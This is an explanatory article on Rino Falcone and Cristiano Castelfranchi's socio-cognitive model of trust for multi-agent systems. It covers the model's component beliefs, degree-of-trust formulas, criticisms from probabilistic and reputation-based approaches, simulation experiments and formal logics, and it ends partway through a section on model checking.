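# Rino Falcone's socio-cognitive model of trust: criticisms and influence

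## What the model says about trust

The socio-cognitive model of trust is a theory of what a person or a computer program must believe and want to rely on another. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi developed it at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies, part of Italy's National Research Council. They wrote for social scientists and for computer scientists who build multi-agent systems, in which autonomous programs with their own goals interact. A program in such a system may have to delegate part of its work to an unfamiliar program, much as a person shopping online may have to rely on an unknown seller. Falcone and Castelfranchi wanted one theory to cover both cases.

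According to his institute, ISTC-CNR, Falcone graduated in physics, once worked in Olivetti's voice laboratory, later directed the institute and coordinates its research group on trust. He developed the whole model jointly with Castelfranchi. In *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998), Castelfranchi and Falcone presented the component beliefs and a first "degree of trust" at a conference in Paris. They published more papers over the next few years and turned the work into a book, *Trust Theory* (2010), which reprints the 1998 paper.

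### Trusting someone about something

In the model, a trustor trusts a trustee about an action and a goal, so "I trust her" is incomplete. The goal is a state of the world that the trustor wants, and the action is what the trustee would do to bring it about. If a homeowner wants a builder to put up a garden wall before winter, the standing wall is the goal and building it is the action. She may trust this builder about walls but not at all about wiring. Later papers combine action and goal into a "task" and add the context in which the trustee will work. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025), who did not develop the theory, reduce it in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* to the same four parts (trustor, trustee, action, goal) plus the belief that the trustee is both able and willing.

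In the model, trusting someone requires having a goal that depends on what they do. A neighbour with no interest in the wall can predict that the builder will finish it, but is not trusting anybody, because nothing the neighbour wants depends on the outcome. In their book, Castelfranchi and Falcone discuss Sandro Castaldo's content analysis of 72 published definitions of trust and complain that the definitions often omit the goal or leave it unstated.

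It also follows that only something with goals and beliefs can trust. The trustee needs neither and may be a tool or a piece of software. The 1998 paper already included reliance on objects as the simplest case, and Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) still argue in their handbook chapter *Trust* that people can trust instruments and technologies.

### The seven beliefs

*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000), the most compact full statement of the model, lists seven beliefs that a trustor holds. The first is the competence belief, that the builder can produce the wall or, more loosely, is useful for this goal. The disposition belief is that he will actually do what the homeowner needs, since competence alone does not get the wall built. The dependence belief is either that she cannot get the wall without him (strong dependence) or that she could,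 but does better by relying on him (weak dependence). The fulfilment belief is that the wall will be standing by winter, thanks to him.

The remaining three beliefs apply because the builder has a mind. The willingness belief is the homeowner's belief that he has decided to do the job and intends to do it. The persistence belief is that this intention is stable, meaning that he has no serious conflict about the work and is not fickle by character. The self-confidence belief is that he knows he can do the job; the authors remark that it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself.

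The seven beliefs on the list do not divide neatly. Disposition means willingness when the trustee is a person, but for an electric drill the matching belief is only that it will work predictably. Fulfilment need not concern the builder, because the homeowner could feel sure that a wall will go up without knowing who will build it. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this "trust that" something will happen and distinguish it from trust in somebody. Dependence overlaps with competence. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), a later companion to *Trust Theory* from the same institute, notes that anyone who believes she depends on another already believes the other able to do the task. She may still not believe that the other is motivated to do it. She can also be wrong about depending on anyone, and rely on an incapable helper for a job she could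 have done herself.

The later versions are shorter, perhaps for such reasons. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi use the goal and three beliefs: that the trustee can do the task, that the trustee will do it, and that outside conditions help or hinder to some extent. The second belief now covers willingness, persistence and availability, and self-confidence is no longer listed separately. Even in this version, the trustor needs what psychologists call a theory of mind, a working picture of what the other party wants and intends, and how a program would acquire one is a practical problem.

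### Attitude, decision and act

All of these beliefs belong to trust as an attitude. In their book, Castelfranchi and Falcone arrange the different meanings of trust in layers. The first layer is the attitude, which consists of evaluations of the trustee and expectations about what the trustee will do. The next layers are the decision to rely on the trustee, the act of relying, and the social relation that the act creates. Some scholars define trust as a belief, others as a willingness or a kind of behaviour. On the layered view, these definitions mostly describe different layers of the same phenomenon.

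Trust as an attitude comes in degrees, but the decision to trust does not, since the homeowner either hires the builder or doesn't. The act of trusting is delegation, which means leaving to the trustee an action that the trustor's own plan needs. The 2000 paper calls trust the "mental counter-part of delegation".

A person can have a trusting attitude without acting on it. The homeowner may think very highly of the builder and hire nobody, because she doesn't need a wall or because too much would be at stake if it fell. She risks nothing until she hires him, but then she can lose her money, her time and the chance to hire another builder, which is why Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the act of trusting as a bet.

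### Internal and external trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone divide the trustor's overall confidence into internal and external trust. Internal trust is trust in the trustee's ability and will. External trust is trust that the circumstances provide the right opportunities and resources, and that nothing interferes. For example, a capable and willing builder may still fail to put up a wall because the bricks come late or the ground freezes. People already make this distinction in ordinary speech. One of Castelfranchi and Falcone's examples is "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed, it is an impossible task!" They pair it with the opposite case, in which the job is easy but the speaker doesn't quite trust the person to do it.

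Trust in the environment can partly stand in for trust in a person, and vice versa. The homeowner needs less trust in the builder before she delegates if the surroundings are safe, and she can accept worse conditions and less supervision if she trusts him strongly. This matters for electronic commerce, which relies heavily on contracts and monitoring. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a buyer who relies on a contract is still trusting, but places more of that trust in the environment and less in the seller. Many people would say instead that the contract replaces trust.

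### The degree of trust

So far nothing has a number attached. In the 2000 paper Castelfranchi and Falcone supply numbers by asking how strongly the trustor holds each belief. They call this strength the belief's degree of credibility, and they multiply:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will do

will do = intention × persistence

Every term is the trustor's estimate and may be mistaken. The opportunity term represents external trust, and the other terms represent internal trust. The result lies between 0 and 1. Three of the seven beliefs, self-confidence, fulfilment and dependence, have no term of their own. Self-confidence is left out for no clear reason, but the other two omissions make sense, since fulfilment is closer to the output of the calculation than to an input, and dependence bears on whether to delegate at all.

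Because the model multiplies its terms, the degree of trust can be well below each of them. If the homeowner puts opportunity, ability, intention and persistence at 0.9 each, her degree of trust is only about 0.66. The result cannot exceed the lowest term, so a builder of doubtful honesty scores low however skilled he is.

Falcone and Castelfranchi state that their formula assumes the strengths of the beliefs are independent of one another. This is plausible for competence and willingness, which *Transitivity in Trust* calls "quite independent", since a person may be eager but useless, or expert but dishonest. The assumption is harder to defend for ability and opportunity, because a few paragraphs before the formula they observe that a trustor who believes in the trustee's powers also expects the trustee to create opportunities and cope with outside problems. For example, a good builder finds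 another supplier when the bricks are late. If the homeowner estimates her chances of getting the bricks without considering who the builder is, and then multiplies, her trust in him comes out too low because it counts an obstacle he would have overcome.

Trusting someone can also make the estimates inaccurate. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a trustee may try harder, and even become more able, because somebody has relied on him. The homeowner's initial figures may therefore no longer hold once she has hired the builder.

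*Transitivity in Trust* later loosened the formula. It treats the degree of trust as some monotonic function of opportunity, ability and willingness, meaning that raising one component never lowers the total. The product is one such function among many. The paper sets aside the ways the components might interfere with one another, so the difficulty about independence remains, though it is no longer tied to a fixed equation.

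The inputs are also ambiguous, because a degree of credibility combines how probable the trustor thinks a fact is with how confident she is in that belief. A homeowner who has seen ten of the builder's walls, half of them crooked, might rate the builder's ability at 0.5, but so might a homeowner who knows nothing about him.

### How much risk is acceptable

To decide whether to delegate, a trustor needs a threshold as well as a degree of trust, and trustors differ in where they set it. Falcone and Castelfranchi give the example of a trustor whose degree of trust, 0.6, just exceeds their threshold of 0.55. In that paper they let the threshold depend only on whether the trustor is prudent or reckless by nature, and admit that this is a strong simplification. Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, in *From Manifesta to Krypta*, make it depend on the value of the goal too.

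The 2000 paper also sets a second limit, a ceiling on acceptable damage. The trustor will not risk a failure above this ceiling, however unlikely the failure is and however large the gain from success. If the wall had to hold back a slope above a school playground, the homeowner might turn down a builder she would happily hire for a flower bed, even though her opinion of him is the same. Without the ceiling, a calculation of expected benefit would accept the damage if its probability were small enough. The authors refer to an earlier workshop paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1999), in *The Dynamics of Trust*, for the full decision rule, which also compares the other trustees and courses of action open to the trustor.

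Separating the threshold from the degree of trust helps diagnose what went wrong. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two forms of over-confidence. In one, the trustor overestimates the trustee. In the other, she judges the trustee correctly but accepts too much risk. Better information would correct only the first. Too little trust also causes problems: the trustor passes over good partners, spends time on needless checks, and gives such detailed orders that the trustee's skill is wasted. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise gathering evidence about a trustee only until more evidence would no longer improve the decision enough to justify the effort.

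### Two trustees with the same score

Suppose the homeowner is considering two builders, A and B, with a threshold of 0.55. She rates both builders' intention and persistence at 0.9, so "will do" is 0.81 for each. A has good working conditions but mediocre skills. B is highly skilled but could start only late in the year, when frost is approaching. The figures are invented, and the arithmetic follows the 2000 formula.

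| | Opportunity | Ability | Will do | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| A after training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| A in perfect conditions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Builder B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| B in better conditions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| B with perfect skill | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Both builders score about 0.36, so the homeowner should hire neither as things stand. Builder A needs training, while B needs an earlier start or a heated shelter over the site. The right remedy would put either builder well above the threshold, but the wrong one, even if carried out perfectly, would raise the score only to 0.41, which is still too low. The homeowner can't tell from the two totals alone which remedy each builder needs.

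Any formula that reduces several beliefs to one number, not just the product used in the example, will give some dissimilar trustees the same score. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that these differences may affect the decision itself as well as the remedies, even when the overall probability is the same. Some people are more willing to gamble on the weather than on a person they doubt, so one trustor would accept B and refuse A, while another would do the opposite.

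Their main claim, that trust is more than a probability or a rating, rests on cases like this one. The example assumes that the homeowner has accurate estimates of every component, which real trustors seldom have. Experiments would have to show whether an agent that keeps the components separate also delegates better than one that only counts past successes.

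## Is trust more than a probability or a reputation score?

Researchers who compute trust from past behaviour might argue that the homeowner doesn't need all these beliefs, only the probability that the wall will be standing by winter.

### The case for a single number

The sociologist Diego Gambetta turned this view into a definition in 1988. In the wording that Castelfranchi and Falcone quote, calling a man trustworthy means that he is likely enough to do something good for us, or at least nothing harmful, for us to consider cooperating with him. The definition applies equally well to a builder, a bank and a computer program. Anyone can also check the probabilities against events. If the homeowner gives each of a hundred builders a probability of 0.8, about eighty should deliver.

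The economist Oliver Williamson (1993) concluded in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* that calling a calculated risk "trust" adds nothing to its analysis and is "redundant at best and can be misleading". A buyer who "trusts" a seller has judged a risk worth taking, and economists already describe such judgments in terms of hazards, safeguards and net benefits. Williamson would keep the word for family, friends and lovers. He also thought that using it in commerce did harm, because it misleads only the innocent, while cynics know that commerce depends on calculation.

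Williamson extended the argument to a case from sociology in which a girl accepts the company of a boy who may assault her. In his account, she either miscalculated or could not think of a polite refusal on the spot, and the concept of trust adds nothing to that explanation.

### How to compute trust from a record

The simplest probabilistic trust model needs only a count of past outcomes. Suppose the builder has put up ten walls for the homeowner, eight good and two bad. Before the first wall she treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives her estimate for the next wall:

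(good outcomes + 1) / (all outcomes + 2) = (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75

The extra 1 and 2 prevent a short record from producing certainty. After one good wall, the estimate is 0.67, while the plain success rate is 1. They hardly matter with a long record, where 80 good walls out of 100 give 0.79 instead of 0.80.

Unlike the socio-cognitive formula, this method can also distinguish a mediocre builder from an unknown one, although both get 0.5. Before a builder has built any walls, the plausible success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. After ten walls, half of them crooked, the rates cluster around 0.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.14.

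But the method cannot distinguish an unskilled builder from an unwilling one. The estimate is 0.75 whether the two walls were bad because the builder laid the bricks poorly or because he left early for a better-paid job.

Estimating trust from counts also requires past encounters. *Trust in multi-agent systems*, a survey by Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), describes a probabilistic model by Mui and colleagues that includes a minimum number of encounters for a reliable estimate. An agent with fewer encounters can ask others about their experience, and a reputation system organises the answers.

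According to the survey, the auction site eBay added up ratings of +1 and −1. The total came out too high because customers who had a bad experience and kept quiet weren't counted. Yu and Singh's method treats a missing rating as uncertainty, neither for nor against the seller, but it assumes that every witness is honest. Schillo and colleagues dropped that assumption and had each agent learn how likely its witnesses were to lie. In Sabater and Sierra's REGRET system, an agent combines its own impressions with those of the groups around it and gives recent ratings more weight. It can also rate a seller separately on price and delivery date. A reputation can therefore be more than a single score, but price and delivery are features of the result and reveal little about the seller's motives.

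Other designers worked on incentives. An agent that cheats can escape its bad reputation by returning under a new name, so changing identity should carry a penalty. Jurca and Faltings proposed paying for a report only when it matches the next report about the same agent, which makes inventing reports unprofitable. In all these systems, the trustor doesn't need a theory of the trustee's mind, which is an advantage for a program that has no good way of forming one.

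### Castelfranchi and Falcone's reply

Castelfranchi and Falcone write that Williamson would be right to eliminate the word "trust" if trust were only a subjective probability. They deny that it is, and they still call for a "non-reductive" definition in their 2020 handbook chapter.

Part of their argument concerns where the probability comes from. They imagine the girl's anxious father questioning his son about the boy. He would ask about the boy's character, upbringing and morals rather than the probability of an assault, and he would not care about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory of trust should explain why some of these facts matter and others don't, which a probability alone cannot do.

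The example is good, but it does not refute Williamson. He could agree that the father needs facts about the boy and still hold that those facts matter only because they change the probability.

The argument from remedies is stronger. A promise, a contract and a training course can all make a good wall more likely, but in different ways. Economists can treat the promise and the contract as incentives. Training changes the builder's ability, regardless of his motivation, and Castelfranchi and Falcone object that an account based on incentives leaves this out. The two builders with equal scores illustrate the same point.

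Their other claim is that the source of a risk may change the decision even when the size of the risk stays the same. An economist can explain this with ordinary decision theory. Someone who would rather lose her money to frost than to a cheat puts different values on the two losses. But to apply those values she needs separate probabilities for frost and cheating, so a single total probability of loss is no longer enough.

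Several probabilities might be enough, however. A statistician can estimate skill, willingness and outside conditions separately, and Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves say that the overall probability should be broken down in roughly this way. Their reply is therefore much stronger against a single score than against probability in general. The remaining dispute is about what trust is. They hold that distrust involves suspicion and a low opinion of somebody, as well as a pessimistic forecast. That seems right about people, but it is less clear whether a program that delegates tasks needs anything like this.

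### The objection about rationality

Ramchurn and colleagues agree that an agent may need to assess a partner's abilities and motives. But they object that Castelfranchi and Falcone based their model on humans, who are not always rational, whereas designers expect programs to be. They argue that the approach lacks the "rational grounding" that learning and reputation models have.

They single out the idea that being relied on can make a trustee try harder. A program that maximises its owner's profit has no reason to try harder unless it gains something by doing so. As a contrast, they cite Brainov and Sandholm's 1999 analysis of trade without enforceable contracts. Brainov and Sandholm found that two agents trade most profitably when each correctly estimates how much the other trusts it, and that both lose when the estimates are wrong.

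Castelfranchi and Falcone consider trust rational when the beliefs behind it rest on good evidence and the degree of trust is high enough for the risk. An observer can use this standard to criticise a trustor, but it does not show that an agent built on the model will do well, so the objection was fair on that point. The objection is weaker when the trustee is a person, because the trustor then needs a model of somebody who is not perfectly rational.

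The objection also depends on a narrow idea of trust. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will keep its word even though it could gain by breaking it. Castelfranchi and Falcone had already rejected such definitions, which they blame on a "Prisoner's Dilemma syndrome". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player profits by betraying the other. Two people carrying a piano upstairs, for example, rely on each other even though neither would gain by letting go.

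Ramchurn and colleagues also suggest using learning and reputation models to supply the beliefs that the socio-cognitive model needs. The model allows this, since Castelfranchi and Falcone list personal experience and reputation among the sources of trust, along with observation, reasoning and stereotypes. Ramchurn and colleagues warn, however, that reasoning about so many factors can take too much computation. Sometimes it is better to design the rules so that honesty is in each participant's interest. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest price, no bidder gains by misstating what the goods are worth to him.

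### What the simulations found

Falcone's group used simulations to test whether agents with separate beliefs delegate better. One experiment, in *Trusting Agents for Trusting Electronic Societies* (Falcone, Barber and colleagues, 2005), used a contract net, in which an agent announces a task, collects offers and picks one. Each of the six agents had a random ability for each task and a single level of willingness. An agent made one to ten attempts, depending on its willingness, and its ability determined how likely each attempt was to succeed. The environment could raise or lower that likelihood.

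In the version that required five successful attempts per task, Falcone and colleagues ran 250 simulations of 100 tasks and reported these average scores, at one point per completed task:

| How the agent chose a partner | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 26.2 |
| Highest ability | 40.6 |
| Highest willingness | 48.0 |
| Best past results | 49.9 |
| Ability and willingness | 57.1 |
| Ability, willingness and environment | 61.4 |

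Using both ability and willingness clearly worked better than using either alone, which supports Castelfranchi and Falcone. But the agent that relied on past results, with no information about ability or willingness, still did slightly better than the agents that had exact information about one of them.

The cognitive agents' success is unsurprising, because they could read the true values the simulator used to determine success or failure. Falcone and colleagues themselves call such a result "quite predictable", so they added errors to the cognitive agent's information. It stayed ahead with errors of up to 40 percent, but it still started with roughly correct knowledge that it had not had to gather. The statistical agent had to learn everything, and it kept one success ratio per partner, averaged over all tasks, although ability varied from task to task.

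The later experiment, *From Manifesta to Krypta*, gave the cognitive agents less information. The title's terms come from Gambetta's own 2001 work with Michael Bacharach. Krypta are a person's hidden qualities, and manifesta are the visible signs of them. Falcone and colleagues created 100 simulated doctors, each with a profession, such as dentist or surgeon, and a temperament, such as careful or impulsive. A trustor could see these categories but not the doctor's exact skills. It delegated one task per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results of 30 trials. A score of 1 meant choosing the best available doctor every time.

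| Information used | Dental task | Dental task, strong noise | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Past results | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Categories | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Categories and past results | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Categories and conditions | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Under strong noise, working conditions could raise or lower a doctor's result by up to 20 percent. Past results then became a poor guide, and agents that could see the conditions did best. This fits the distinction between internal and external trust, although those agents received error-free information about every doctor's conditions from the simulator. When the noise was only 5 percent, the agent that used all three kinds of information did worse (0.93) than the agent that ignored conditions (0.97). Falcone and colleagues suspect that the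 first agent gave conditions too much weight.

The infection task required no particular specialism, so categories narrowed the search much less. The gap between categories and past results shrank to 0.08. Agents that combined the two took about 75 rounds to settle on a doctor, compared with 25 for tasks with a matching specialism.

On the noiseless dental task, the statistical agent scored lower than the best cognitive agents because it took longer to find the best doctor. It tried all 100 doctors once, which took 100 rounds, and then stayed with the best one. A hundred rounds at the random level of 0.52 and a hundred at 1 average 0.76, which is exactly its score. The best cognitive agents found the same doctor in only 25 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds with the same doctors, the gap would shrink, with scores of about 0.95 for the statistical agent and 0.99 for the best cognitive agents.

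The experiment mainly shows that categories save time with strangers. This helps when agents come and go, because a trustor that must try everybody may never finish. But the researchers gave the categories only to the cognitive agents, and they assumed that visible signs never deceive, whereas an unqualified dentist can put up a brass plate. Falcone and colleagues also admit that the statistical approach they compared against was "naive".

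Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Facing Openness with Socio Cognitive Trust and Categories*. All their agents could see the signs and learn from results, while five of the 100 doctors changed every round. A neural network, which learns patterns from examples and has no built-in beliefs about competence or willingness, reached a score of about 0.95, compared with about 0.85 for the socio-cognitive agent. But the socio-cognitive agent learned faster. Its prediction error fell below 0.1 after 16 rounds, compared with about 32 for the network. Good prior knowledge about which categories suited the task cut its learning time to six rounds, while misleading prior knowledge increased it to about 50. In this experiment, the structure of the socio-cognitive model helped early on, but the network later performed better.

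None of these experiments tests the argument from remedies, because no trustor could train a doctor, pay him more or improve his working conditions. A fairer comparison would give the socio-cognitive and numerical agents the same signs, some of them misleading, and the same record of results. It would include two numerical agents, one with a single success rate and another with separate probabilities for skill, willingness and conditions. Each agent would have to choose a remedy as well as a partner. If the single-rate agent did as well as the others, Castelfranchi and Falcone would lose their best argument. If only the agent with separate probabilities matched the socio-cognitive one, separating the causes would matter, but a program would not need a special theory of trust to do it.

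### Joining the two approaches

*Combining Cognitive with Computational Trust Reasoning* (Staab and Engel, 2008) divides trust reasoning into four steps. The agent observes what happened, interprets it as a good or bad experience, computes trust from the experiences, and then decides. It uses cognitive reasoning to interpret what happened and can use any standard formula to compute trust.

Interpretation matters because the same failure can mean different things. In this scheme, a failure is excusable if the environment interfered, every comparable agent would also have failed, and the trustee did its best. Suppose one of the builder's two bad walls cracked in a frost that would have cracked any builder's wall. If the homeowner leaves that wall out, eight good walls and one bad give (8 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 0.82, compared with 0.75 when all ten walls are counted.

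Staab and Engel also consider chains of dependence. If the builder's brick supplier lets him down, the homeowner should not think less of his bricklaying, but she may still look for another builder while he depends on that supplier. Their hardest case is an agent that behaves well until others rely on it and then cheats. They argue that no formula for updating trust can deal with such an agent if the interpretation ignores intentions.

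The proposal presents a design but no experiment, and it relies on other researchers' methods for the difficult part, recognising intentions. Combining everything into one number would also bring back the old problem. But Staab and Engel allow one job to produce several experiences, so the homeowner could keep separate counts for skill and willingness. If both bad walls came from poor bricklaying, her estimates would be 0.75 for skill and 0.92 for willingness. If the builder had instead walked off two jobs, willingness would be 0.75 and skill 0.9, since she would have seen only eight finished walls, all good.

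## Can the model be computed and measured?

In the first of these experiments, the simulator told the cognitive agents how able and willing their partners were. Outside a simulation, an agent has to form these beliefs itself, and critics object that Castelfranchi and Falcone never explained how.

### Where do the beliefs come from?

Chandrasekharan (2002) made this complaint four years after the first paper on the model. A trustor needs a picture of the trustee's mind, but the model does not specify how she forms one. A programmer would have to supply it in advance, and Chandrasekharan doubted that anyone could do so for every situation an agent might meet. In one example, a taxi driver has often driven a passenger safely, but this time the passenger sees him come out of a bar. He may only have looked in on a friend, but most passengers would still find another taxi. A program would first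 have to recognise that the bar matters, among everything else it could observe. Chandrasekharan used the example to criticise an earlier trust model by Stephen Marsh, but thought most of the same criticisms applied to Castelfranchi and Falcone's.

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, compared 18 models and asked whether each specifies how an agent computes its evaluations. Only Castelfranchi and Falcone's model and a later refinement of it in formal logic failed this test outright. The reviewers concluded that cognitive models are usually clear in concept but weak in computation. They also saw an advantage in cognitive models, because an agent that stores the reasons for its trust can explain its decisions and examine its own reasoning. The computational weakness is not inevitable, since the reviewers' own model is, by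 their criteria, both cognitive and fully worked out. It feeds the output of a reputation system into a BDI agent, a program built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

Ramchurn and colleagues objected in 2004 that socio-cognitive models assume that agents know one another's motives. This problem is harder to solve than a missing procedure. The homeowner can judge a builder's skill from his old walls, but a builder who plans to leave for a better-paid job has good reason to hide that plan. Their warning about the amount of computation is easier to answer. It concerned an agent that weighs motives, reputation and learned strategies all at once, whereas the socio-cognitive formula needs only three multiplications. Most of the work is in gathering the evidence and inferring beliefs from it.

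Chandrasekharan proposed shifting some of this work to the trustee. A peahen can judge a male's health by his tail instead of by how he flies, fights and feeds, because only a healthy bird can maintain a large one. A builder who offers a ten-year guarantee sends a similar signal if bad walls would ruin him. The homeowner then does not need to work out what the builder is thinking, as long as a dishonest builder could not offer the same guarantee and disappear.

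### Multiply the beliefs or take the weakest?

Once an agent has its beliefs, it still has to combine them. The 2000 formula multiplies them, so four beliefs of 0.9 give a degree of trust of about 0.66. Another rule uses the weakest belief, which gives 0.9. With a threshold of 0.7, a homeowner who multiplies turns the builder away, while one who takes the weakest belief hires him, even though they hold the same beliefs about him.

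| Four component beliefs | Product | Weakest belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the beliefs is correct if they are probabilities, the wall needs all four conditions, and the conditions are independent. Suppose each condition holds in 90 of 100 jobs. If the failures are independent, all four conditions hold together in about 66 jobs. If all four conditions fail in the same ten jobs, they hold together in 90. If no two failures occur in the same job, they hold together in only 60. Using the weakest belief as the probability that all four conditions hold therefore gives the highest value the figures allow.

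Correlation between ability and willingness can therefore change the decision. If skilled builders also tend to be more willing, both conditions hold together more often than the 81 percent that multiplication gives. If the other two beliefs remain independent, the chance of success passes the 0.7 threshold once the correlation exceeds about 0.6. But the best builders could just as plausibly be less willing, because they are in demand and may leave for another job, and the chance of success could then fall to about 0.65.

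Multiplying the beliefs also lowers the result when they overlap. Chandrasekharan pointed out that competence and disposition, as Castelfranchi and Falcone define them, already cover fulfilment. A programmer who still added fulfilment as a fifth term of 0.9 would lower the product from 0.66 to 0.59, even though the weakest belief was still 0.9 and the programmer had learned nothing new about the builder.

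The weakest-belief rule has its own justification in a logic of graded belief, which Hübner, Lorini and colleagues used to build a trusting agent in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*. In this logic, an agent orders possible situations from most to least plausible, and a stronger belief holds further down the order. If the builder is able in all situations up to one point and willing in all situations up to another, he is both able and willing up to the earlier point. This reasoning is sound when strengths rank beliefs, but a strength of 0.9 then doesn't mean a 90% chance of a good wall, and the homeowner should not compare it with a threshold she chose as a probability. The rule also uses only the weakest belief, so a builder with one weakness gets the same score as a builder with four equally serious ones.

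Falcone and Castelfranchi's later requirement, that raising one component never lowers the total, does not settle the matter, because both rules meet it.

### Weights set by hand

Falcone's group also tried adding the beliefs together. In *A fuzzy approach to a belief-based trust computation*, Falcone, Pezzulo and Castelfranchi presented a first implementation of the model as a fuzzy cognitive map, in which the influence of each belief could change with the situation and the agent's personality. Such a map is a network of concepts joined by arrows, with weights showing how strongly one concept affects another. The program computes each concept's value from the weighted sum of the values that feed into it, repeating this until the values settle.

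The agents that chose among simulated doctors used a map of this kind. Falcone and colleagues gave internal factors a weight of 1.0 in the final trust value and external factors a weight of 0.5. Within the internal factors, experience and abilities had a weight of 1.0 and dispositions 0.5. A final step compressed the result to a value between −1, for complete mistrust, and 1. A value of 0 could mean either that the agent had no information or that its evidence conflicted.

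A designer can see from such a map which belief produced a result, which is much harder with a neural network. But Falcone and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and they did not take the skill ranges for dentists and surgeons from real data either. With these weights, a skilled but thoroughly unwilling builder can still come out as trustworthy. If the builder scores 0.9 for ability and −0.9 for disposition, with neutral conditions and no past experience, the weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. Multiplication would not allow skill to make up for unwillingness. The weight for external factors also stayed at 0.5 whether the noise was weak or strong, which may be why conditions counted for too much when it was weak.

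The map also leaves out links between conditions and ability. Falcone and colleagues give the example of ice on the road, which makes the journey harder and the driver less able. They suggest that agents could learn the weights, and they report that learning improved accuracy in their work at the time. Venanzi and colleagues partly explained where beliefs come from by having agents learn how visible signs relate to real abilities. Both solutions make the model easier to use but rely on records of past results, as probabilistic trust models do.

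### From a logic to a working agent

Andreas Herzig, Emiliano Lorini and colleagues worked on defining the beliefs precisely. In their logic, as Hübner and colleagues present it, the homeowner trusts the builder if she wants a standing wall and believes that he can lay the bricks (capability), that laying them will produce the wall (power), and that he intends to lay them (intention). In *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini developed their own logic, which also covers distrust and comparative trust.

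When definitions are exact, their consequences can be worked out. In Herzig and Lorini's logic, anyone who can perform an action and prefers to will perform it, and nobody acts without preferring to. Being capable and intending to act is then equivalent to acting. Hübner and colleagues therefore replaced the beliefs about capability and intention with a single belief that the trustee will act. The definition concerns trust here and now, so it cannot represent a builder who is able and intends to finish but gives up halfway. Castelfranchi and Falcone had included the persistence belief for this case.

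Hübner and colleagues wrote their agent in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, and tested it in ART, a simulated contest between art appraisers. Each appraiser knows some eras of painting better than others and has to ask competitors for opinions on part of its work. Competitors may lie about their expertise. The appraisers compete to earn the most money, and accurate appraisals attract more clients.

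The agent formed its beliefs from simple records. It believed that a competitor would act if that competitor had answered more than 90 percent of its past requests. To judge power, it kept an accuracy score for each competitor and era, starting at 0.5. After each round it averaged the old score with the latest accuracy, so a first appraisal that was 20 percent off would raise the score to 0.65. It trusted only competitors that scored above 0.5 and that it believed to be sincere, and it judged a competitor insincere if an appraisal was off by more than ten times the painting's true value. The degree of trust was the weaker of the two beliefs. The belief that a competitor would act always exceeded 0.9, so it mostly determined which competitors were eligible, and the accuracy score usually determined their ranking.

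In the first experiment, Hübner and colleagues entered the agent against the four best appraisers from the 2008 contest, along with one honest and one cheating agent. Averaged over ten runs, it finished in the second-placed group, a respectable result for an agent that nobody had tuned and that did not ask others about reputation. Hübner and colleagues acknowledge that the result depended heavily on how the agent formed its beliefs and on the thresholds they chose.

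The second experiment compared four versions of the agent. One used both beliefs, two used only one belief each, and the last trusted everybody. The other participants were four honest agents, one cheat and two "lazy" agents, which claimed to be experts but never delivered an opinion. The version with both beliefs earned the most. After about eight rounds it rarely asked the lazy agents, while the version that considered only power kept asking them as often as the honest ones.

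This is some evidence for keeping the components separate, although the lazy agents were an ideal test case because they were designed to be able but unwilling. The experimenters knew that these agents lacked the intention to answer, but the trusting agent could detect only that they didn't answer, and it would have treated inability the same way. A statistical agent with one count for answers and another for accuracy could have made the same choices. The theory was useful for choosing which two counts to keep, but their values came from past behaviour.

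### Checking trust by machine

Before releasing a system, designers may want to know whether its users could come to trust it too much. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, adapted model checking to such questions. A model checker is a program that takes a mathematical description of a system and works out whether the system has a stated property. One of their examples is a game in which Alice may invest $10 with Bob, who can turn their combined $15 into $40 and then either share the money equally or keep it all. A designer could ask whether Alice will eventually trust Bob to share with a probability of at least 0.7.

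Huang and Kwiatkowska define competence and willingness separately. Competence trust is the chance of success if the trustee adopts the best intention available to him. Disposition trust is the chance of success under the worst intention he may actually have. In both cases the trustor averages this chance over the situations she considers possible.

Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the builder's cement mixer works. If he works carefully, the wall will succeed with probability 0.95 with the mixer and 0.5 without it. If he hurries, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the definitions:

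competence trust = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

disposition trust = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

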